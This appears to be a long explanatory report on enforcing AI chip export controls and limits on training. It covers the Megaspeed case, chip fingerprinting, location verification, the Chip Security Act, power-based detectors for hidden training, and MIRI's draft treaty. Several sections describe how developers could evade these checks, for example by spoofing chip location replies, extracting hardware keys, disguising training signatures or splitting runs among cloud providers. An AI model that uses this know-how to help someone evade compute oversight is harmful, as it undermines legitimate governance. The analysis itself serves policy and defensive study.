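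Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and prosecutors have not charged the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export law. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, also denies that its listed Singapore unit ever diverted restricted chips.

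The government listed Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts how effective the listing is because it lacks a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing American technology. The Commerce bureau in charge replied that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chips are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

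Until then, much had depended on Nvidia's own checks, and Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" to China. A company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution. Senators asked Huang about the statement a year later, and Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* quotes his answer that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed diverted chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also told the senators he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

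### What officials claim about DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official, whom Reuters did not name, said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on banned Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. According to the Reuters story, which Telegraph India carried as *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, DeepSeek did not respond, Nvidia declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

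In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, made a similar claim under his own name. He said that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Neither official published evidence, but some has since come from the models. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. These numbers depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Traces of them survive training. Will DePue describes a search for the combinations of seed and hardware that reproduce the traces found in published models in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Unemployment Labs published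 in November 2026. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4 model and two recent Moonshot models matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from both companies matched Hopper.

The matches do not look like chance. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should lie about 8 standard deviations from the average. The strongest evidence for each Blackwell model lay between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

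DePue cautions that the traces identify only the chip that created the starting numbers, so it is an inference that the same kind of chip did the training. The traces also do not show where the chip was or whether the developer had used it illegally. The finding therefore supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. The method also needs a published model, so it would not work on one that a developer keeps for internal use.

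### ByteDance's rental in Norway

Chinese developers can rent Blackwell chips abroad instead of smuggling them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a Singapore subsidiary to rent 2,304 B200 chips in a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, owned by the British company Nscale. The Financial Times reported that the deal was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. American rules restricted shipping such chips to China but allowed Chinese companies to rent them elsewhere.

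This deal also came to light through a loan. When Nscale filed to sell shares in the United States, a supporting document included a $105 million loan agreement with Macquarie, an Australian bank, that named the ByteDance subsidiary as a significant customer. Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how the subsidiary used the chips and to report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations" that might break American export rules. The agreement therefore gave a private lender more insight into the work than any law on training runs would have given a regulator.

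The difference in scale between the Shanghai rack and the Norwegian cluster is large. The time a training run takes is:

time = training FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved in practice, was about 40% for Meta's H100s. Nvidia's published peak speeds, for calculations with 8-bit numbers, are about 5 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip in a GB300 rack and 4.5 × 10^15 for a B200. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that software can skip half of the numbers.) For a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

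GB300 rack: 10^25 / (72 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.2 years

Rented cluster: 10^25 / (2,304 × 4.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10^6 seconds, or about 28 days

With the more precise 16-bit numbers that Meta used for Llama 3.1, both chips run at half the speed, so the rack would need over four years and the cluster about eight weeks. At 8-bit precision, the cluster could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about nine months.

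One banned rack is therefore no proof of a frontier training run. It matters more as a sign of a supply route that could bring in more, because ten such racks would finish the same 10^25 FLOP run in about 80 days. The cluster ByteDance rented in Norway was large enough for a serious training run by itself. DePue estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and ByteDance rented about that many. No public evidence shows what ByteDance computed there, and it may have used the chips to run existing models for customers.

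According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a US Commerce Department rule from November 2026 is a first step towards keeping Chinese firms from using clusters that could train advanced models. It is unclear whether the rule affects the Nscale deal.

People disagree about whether the controls are worth keeping despite the leaks. Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry, while sales would keep the country dependent on American technology. He has a financial interest in that conclusion. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, argues that sales would help China's chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls remain useful but, because of smuggling and more efficient methods, cannot by themselves determine who develops AI.

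DePue's results fit the view that controls slow some developers down. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and several other Chinese developers still matched Hopper chips. However, these companies may have had other reasons to stay with older hardware.

### Chip registries

Bloomberg had the rack's serial number but could not find out who had bought it. That information would be in a chip registry, a central list of advanced chips with the owner and expected location of each one. The manufacturer would enter a chip when it leaves the factory, and every later owner would report selling, moving or disposing of it. An official with a serial number could then look up the last registered owner and ask them how the chip got to Shanghai.

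A registry is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because so few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could produce chips with fine enough circuitry in 2023. Registering chips already sold would be much harder, since some owners have good reason not to come forward.

A registry is weak because it records what owners declare. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. Its registry entry could look normal until somebody checked whether the chips were still in Malaysia.

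### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can check by visiting, but visits are slow and expensive. The main alternative uses the time a chip takes to answer a message over the internet. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, sets out a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The operator sets up "landmark" servers at known places, with more of them near sensitive borders. The servers message one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region.
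2. The chip connects to a landmark and signs its messages with a secret key stored in its hardware, which shows which chip is answering.
3. Several landmarks each measure the round trip about 20 times. They keep the shortest time, because heavy traffic can only add delay.
4. Software turns each time into a maximum distance and works out the region that satisfies all of them.
5. The operator repeats the test over hours or days, compares the result with the registry, and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

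The method rests on a physical limit. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and it answers a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 400 km from Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds.

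A fast answer shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might come from Shanghai or from a congested network in Malaysia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever controls the machine can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. The method is also more precise when a landmark is close by. In the paper's tests, it placed a B200 chip within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but an older chip only within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

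Smugglers can also evade a location check by faking a chip's reply or not replying. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A computer in Malaysia could then reply in the name of a chip in Shanghai. They propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware, which has worked in small tests. A chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet cannot reply at all, so a missing reply may have an innocent cause. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that officials can learn little from the method while chips are being shipped or sitting in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. She suggests using it as a first alarm, followed by video checks or inspections.

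*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that location checks will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia is developing a version of the checks that would use its own servers. Given the events of the past two years, an outside operator seems clearly preferable.

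Cost is probably not the main obstacle. One estimate for setup and maintenance is below $1 million over several years, with a few dozen landmarks. Another is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Both are small compared with the $4.6 billion that Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia equipment, but neither includes the cost of the inspectors needed to follow up alarms.

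### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require such checks on advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version. The Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a country of concern, but it could choose among several kinds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip as options.

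That choice would largely determine how useful the law is, because a company's own statement adds little to what a registry already contains. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 refers to "periodic" inspections, which might give an owner time to move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and the department could address it with unannounced visits. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

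The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could of course do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. A more serious objection is that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location and buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead.

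The bill was close to passing in early December. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both houses still had to vote on the package.

Even then, officials could only learn that a chip had moved, and could not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. The law might also cover rented chips, depending on who had to hold the licence. ByteDance's cluster would pass every test under the present bill, because the chips were in Norway, where they were supposed to be, and a location check does not show what a chip is computing.

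## Experiments in telling hidden AI training from other computing

An AI chip can train a model, serve a chatbot's users, simulate the weather or mine cryptocurrency. In 2026 several researchers tested whether sensors can distinguish training from other work without reading code or data. Their detectors are right about 97–98% of the time on a test bench. But illicit training is presumably rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, which makes the detectors less useful.

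### How training differs from running a finished model

Inference, which means running a finished model, needs only a forward pass to make the prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which accounts for four of the six operations in the formula for training FLOP, and then an update to the parameters. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference on it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a fundamental constraint. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but cannot change the parameters without it.

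Training on many chips also produces a regular pattern in power draw. The chips work on different data and must combine their results before any of them can continue, so their power draw rises together while they compute and drops by roughly 30% while they communicate. This cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve users don't share such a cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the software keeps adding and removing them.

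To tell AI training from other computing, a detector has to follow how a chip's activity changes over time, because a single snapshot is not enough. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 chip, and 101 of them had about the same ratio of arithmetic to data movement as training.

### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, published in June 2026, used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Their software recorded nine measurements every second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None of these reveals the model or its training data, and reading them does not noticeably slow the chip.

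The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers had tried to disguise. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were idle chips or other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and physics simulations. Software turned each half-minute of readings into 166 statistics, such as how high the power draw was on average and how regularly it repeated. The researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the answers of 400 decision trees, on labelled examples and then tested it on other runs.

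The detector was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other computing. When the researchers left one chip model out of the examples the detector learned from and then tested it on that model, it still classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises and then retrained the detector to recognise them, producing 20 families of disguise. To simulate a disguise that a regulator had never seen, they left one family at a time out of the detector's examples. The detector then caught 92.2% of the disguised training on average, but less than 90% for five of the families. Its accuracy was only 43–87% on the hardest disguises, which the researchers had designed with full knowledge of how the previous detector worked. After it was retrained on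 examples of those disguises, it caught them all.

A regulator should probably plan around the lower figures, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake would not choose a disguise that the regulator already knows. However, the detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, and frontier training always needs many chips.

The largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, while Meta used up to 16,384 for its largest Llama model. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain recognisable because the machines have to communicate so much, but they did not test this. Real data centres also run more kinds of work than the experiment did, some of which might look like training.

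### How many alarms would be true

In the experiment, 97.4% of the detector's alarms were correct. But 62% of the runs were training, and a regulator would face a very different mix. Suppose that operators have declared their lawful training and the regulator has set it aside, so that any training among the remaining jobs is illicit. If *p* is the share of those jobs that are illicit, then:

share of alarms that are true = 0.989*p* / (0.989*p* + 0.0306(1 − *p*))

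If 100 of 10,000 jobs are illicit, the detector flags about 99 of them and about 303 of the 9,900 innocent jobs, so only about a quarter of the flagged jobs are illicit. If only 10 of the 10,000 are illicit, it flags nearly all of them and about 306 innocent jobs, so about 3% of the flagged jobs are illicit. If those 10 used the hardest disguise and the detector caught only 43% of them, the share would be about 1.4%.

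If 1 job in 1,000 is illicit, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly one-thirtieth of the rate in the experiment, for half of the alarms to be correct. Raising recall from 98.9% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are correct.

This calculation treats the experiment's rates as rates for whole jobs, although the detector judged half-minute windows. A week-long job contains about 20,000 such windows, so if one suspicious window were enough to trigger an alarm, almost every long job would trigger one. A rule that requires suspicion to persist could do much better than 3.06%, except for innocent jobs that look like training the whole time.

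A regulator would therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to look further, and could not fairly punish anyone on that basis alone. The easiest next steps are to watch the job for longer and compare it with what the operator declared. Since the detector produces a probability, the regulator could also raise the level that counts as an alarm, but the detector would then miss more of the well-disguised runs.

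A second test of a different kind would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Suppose it caught 96% of illicit jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent ones. In the 1-in-1,000 case, it would reduce the 316 alarms to about 13, of which 9 or 10 would be true. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because most of these detectors rely on power draw and the same innocent job could trigger both. To follow up on the remaining alarms, the regulator would need the authority to demand records and enough inspectors to visit sites. It would also need rules to protect the trade secrets of the many innocent companies it investigated.

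### Sensors that the operator cannot tamper with

The results above assume that the readings are genuine. This is fairly safe when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer does not control the host computer's basic software. But a developer that owns its data centre controls all of the software and could send a regulator false readings, which no improvement to the detector would prevent.

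Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the chips would need:

- a way to read the sensors that the operator's software cannot alter
- a signature from a secret key in the hardware, so that nobody can replace the readings or replay old ones
- a check at start-up that nobody has changed the monitoring program

Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026) that tamper-resistant ways of reading chips' sensors do not yet exist. For developers that own their chips, the 98.2% figure therefore applies to a system that nobody can deploy yet.

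Alternatively, the inspector can own the sensor and keep it outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip and recorded the current about 10 million times per second. Five-second recordings were enough for a detector to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models that were new to it. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise because the chip briefly draws much less power.

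Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A detector that had not been trained on a given disguise still caught at least 99% of training under three of them. It caught only 48–88% under the fourth, but adding a rule that checks for the update raised this to at least 98%. However, inspectors need physical access to the hardware, and probably a continuous presence on site.

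Outside sensors can also pick up what the chip's own sensors miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a cheap smart plug and found that some disguises made the rest of the machine draw at least 100 watts more than ordinary AI work did. The chip's own readings did not show this increase.

Unlike these detectors, which learn what training looks like, the one in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, so the detector needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it. On the test day it found all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared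 work.

One false alarm is weak evidence for a rate, but even a rate that low would produce about 1,900 false alarms per hour across 16,384 chips with a probe on each. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before reacting. Kimpson tested only one chip, with a very small model.

His detector also depends entirely on the reference recordings. In one test with badly chosen recordings, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during the declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run some known training to check that the alarm still works. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless physics simulation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation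 and may turn out to have a legitimate explanation.

### A power meter for a whole building

It would be much simpler to put one meter on a building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this idea in October with simulated data centres. They looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The difficulty is that this rhythm drifts, since one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. They borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a faint tone as its pitch changes:

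1. The software cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power draw fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. It searches for the path through the frames that best follows a strong rhythm without large jumps in frequency.
4. It raises an alarm if the path scores higher than 99% of simulated recordings in which inference takes the place of the large training run.

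The score in the last two steps is:

score = (total strength along the path − penalty for jumps) / number of frames

This method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. A basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

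The researchers then tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. The most effective one hid the run in 73% of the five-minute recordings. It did not slow the chips down, but in a test with a small model, training took 93% more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to a model like Meta's, a 67-day run would take about 129 days. Another strong disguise required 267% more computation, and the meter still detected every such run within six hours.

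A real run lasts for weeks, so the meter can accumulate evidence. For each recording, the software works out *p*, the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high, and converts it into a weight:

e = 1 / (2√*p*)

The detection rule multiplies the weights of all the recordings together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If only 1 in 400 innocent recordings would look as suspicious as a given recording (*p* = 1/400), that recording has a weight of 10, so three of them bring the product to 1,000. A typical innocent recording, with *p* = 0.5, has a weight of about 0.7 and lowers the product. If the recordings are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at an innocent site stays below 0.1%, however long the meter runs.

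The rule caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day, but 25 of the 200 simulated runs with that disguise would probably have gone undetected no matter how long the meter ran. The low false-alarm rate matters more to a regulator. With 87% detection and 0.1% false alarms, about 47% of alarms would be true if 1 site in 1,000 were training illicitly, compared with 3% in the earlier example.

The result is promising, but it depends on real data centres behaving like the simulated ones. Operators keep measurements of whole facilities confidential, so the researchers had to simulate them. They based their simulation of training on published figures, but they built the one for inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They also measured the overhead of the disguises on a single chip with a 30-million-parameter model, more than 10,000 times smaller than Meta's largest.

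The meter also picks up similar rhythms from sources other than training. In further simulations, the researchers tested harmless sources, including a non-AI program that repeats itself, a power controller that oscillates, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Their detectors mistook each of these for training at least 97% of the time. A site with any of these sources would repeatedly trigger false alarms even if it did no training, so inspectors would first have to learn each site's normal rhythms. They also can't attach a meter to an undeclared site that they don't know exists.

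Even a correct alarm does not show how large the run is, and officials need to know the size to apply a compute threshold. Total energy use is a poor guide, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely and the operator controls most of the causes. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. In practice, they found a way to hide at least 41%.

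Inspectors could reduce the worst case to 5.9% if they could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and impose several other restrictions. At the speed Meta achieved, 5.9% of a year's work by 16,384 H100 chips would still be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. A power meter is therefore better for detecting training than for proving that it has stayed below a limit.

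### Runs split among cloud providers

A developer that rents chips could divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports on large transactions. A provider that sees only its own part may have no reason to be suspicious, even if its sensors work perfectly.

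Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect training runs split into smaller jobs to stay under a legal threshold. Each provider would check its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which would add up the computation in each customer's consecutive jobs. It would also combine simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data, since the parts of a training run normally have to communicate. If the total exceeded the threshold, or the combined speed were high enough to reach it within a few years, an inspector would examine the jobs more closely.

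The providers would have to report jobs far smaller than the legal limit. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest looking at any job above 10^24. At Meta's speed, 1,000 H100 chips would reach that in about a month. Plenty of companies might rent that much computing power to serve customers or run simulations, so this rule would flag many innocent jobs. Seferis and Fist would rather accept some unnecessary inspections than miss a dangerous run, and they think the burden is bearable because so few companies can afford frontier training.

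Seferis and Fist argue from five assumptions and did not test their argument on real jobs. Four of the assumptions seem reasonable: fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, these providers can measure the relevant quantities, they can identify their customers, and a developer would not want to wait years for a model that competitors will have overtaken. The fifth, that providers will share what they know with one another or a central body, is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do this only partially today, and that international sharing would require countries to cooperate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also concludes that detection will be difficult without such sharing.

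Technical progress could also undermine the method, which fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, with little communication between them. Distributed training, in which one run uses several sites linked by a network, already needs much less communication than it used to. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which it fell about 500-fold. They argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data in a frontier run, and they point out that the experiments used only four servers with eight chips each.

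The models in those experiments had at most a billion parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The largest of these is still about one-fortieth the size of Meta's largest Llama model, and nobody knows whether training spread across continents can keep up with the frontier. If it does, according to the review, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs by their physical traces.

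## A proposed treaty on large training runs and the search for hidden sites

A detector or power meter helps only at a site that inspectors know about and can enter. To limit training worldwide, governments would also have to find undeclared sites, including any that another government is hiding. The most detailed plan for this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI.

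In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. They concede that governments currently lack the political will for this. The draft is still worth studying for people who reject its purpose, because any international limit on training would raise the same problem of hidden sites.

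### What the treaty would ban

The treaty would divide training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to report the run in advance, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would need permission.

The treaty would set a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. Developers have published the parameters of many powerful models, so governments can no longer stop people from using them, but governments might be able to prevent large improvements to them.

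These limits are far below current practice. Training Llama 3.1-405B used about 38 times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better methods.

The treaty would also require governments to register any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. These chips would have to be in monitored facilities, though their owners could keep ownership and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

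The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At half of the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 16 chips perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval fairly quickly, but a banned one would take far longer.

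Like the compute thresholds in existing laws, the limit of 16 chips would offer less protection as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To protect equally well after *t* years, the limit on unregistered clusters would have to be:

16 / 3^t H100s

That is fewer than two chips after two years and less than one after three. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better AI chips and into making general-purpose training much more efficient. This may be its most controversial part, and it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project on a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, but they reply that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers,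 and governments could interview them and keep track of their jobs.

### Who would inspect whom

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body under the Council would coordinate the inspections, and each Council member could veto its decisions.

Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP could start, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and either country could refuse. Registered facilities would also accept continuous monitoring, for example by inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If the technical body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

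Each government would first search its own territory and have 120 days to register its clusters while other members observed. But a government might not search thoroughly for a project of its own, so the treaty would also allow challenge inspections, or visits to a suspected site at short notice. Any member could request one, and if the Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

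The weak point is the Council's unanimity rule, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that other countries could presume a violation when a government refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear matters. The two powers would probably rely mainly on their own intelligence agencies to watch each other, so the treaty gives both powers everything the technical body learns.

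### How to find an undeclared site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres, sorted into three groups. The first group requires little or no access to the suspected country, the second requires that country's approval, and the third requires special rules for the hardware. The first group matters most early in a search, because a government with something to hide is unlikely to approve a visit.

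**Satellite images** need no approval. A site with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large building, an electrical substation and cooling equipment that gives off visible heat. Smaller sites are harder to recognise, and no image shows what the chips are computing. Images can be especially useful during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that a data centre on the seabed would be easiest to detect while ships were building or servicing it. Its heat would rarely be detectable afterwards.

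**Power records** can reveal large sites too. One H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much as a small city. The transmission lines for such a site show up even in public satellite images. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use this much power, so somebody still has to visit the site. A cluster of only 1,000 chips draws roughly 1.4 megawatts, including its servers and network equipment, and would hardly stand out in an industrial area.

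**Supplier records** work for clusters of any size, because every chip comes from a factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and a handful of firms build the servers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips through this narrow supply chain more reliable than looking for secret buildings. However, sales records and chip registries don't show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

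**Financial investigation** can find chips that are missing from sales records, as Bloomberg's reporters did when they read loan papers from Shanghai. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, expects investigators to easily notice a private company in a market economy making purchases on the scale of a frontier run. They would learn less about a project that a government funds directly.

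**Intelligence agencies** can intercept messages and recruit informants without the host country's consent, and they may be the only outsiders who can learn anything about a military site. Other countries have to decide whether to believe what the agencies report. An agency may refuse to show its evidence to protect a source, and its government may have its own reasons to accuse a rival.

**Inspections** can confirm or dismiss a suspicion that other methods have raised. Server racks and cooling systems are unmistakable from inside a building, and inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras without any new technology. But they first need to know which building to visit, and 20 visits a year would cover little of a country the size of China or the United States.

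Whistleblowers can reveal where a hidden site is, because even a secret project needs builders, technicians and suppliers. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, void any confidentiality agreement that forbids reporting, and offer them asylum abroad.

Researchers disagree about how much whistleblowers would help. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for checking on other countries, whatever the size of the cluster. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, thinks they would be highly effective against private developers but not against governments. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers would be, because that depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Rahman's distinction seems right. A company employee can report to an official in the same city, but an engineer at a military site might risk prison,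 and asylum only helps people who can leave the country.

The table combines the treaty's planned timetable for registering clusters with ratings of three methods for checking on another country. Scher and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and have not tested them.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Inspections |
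|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
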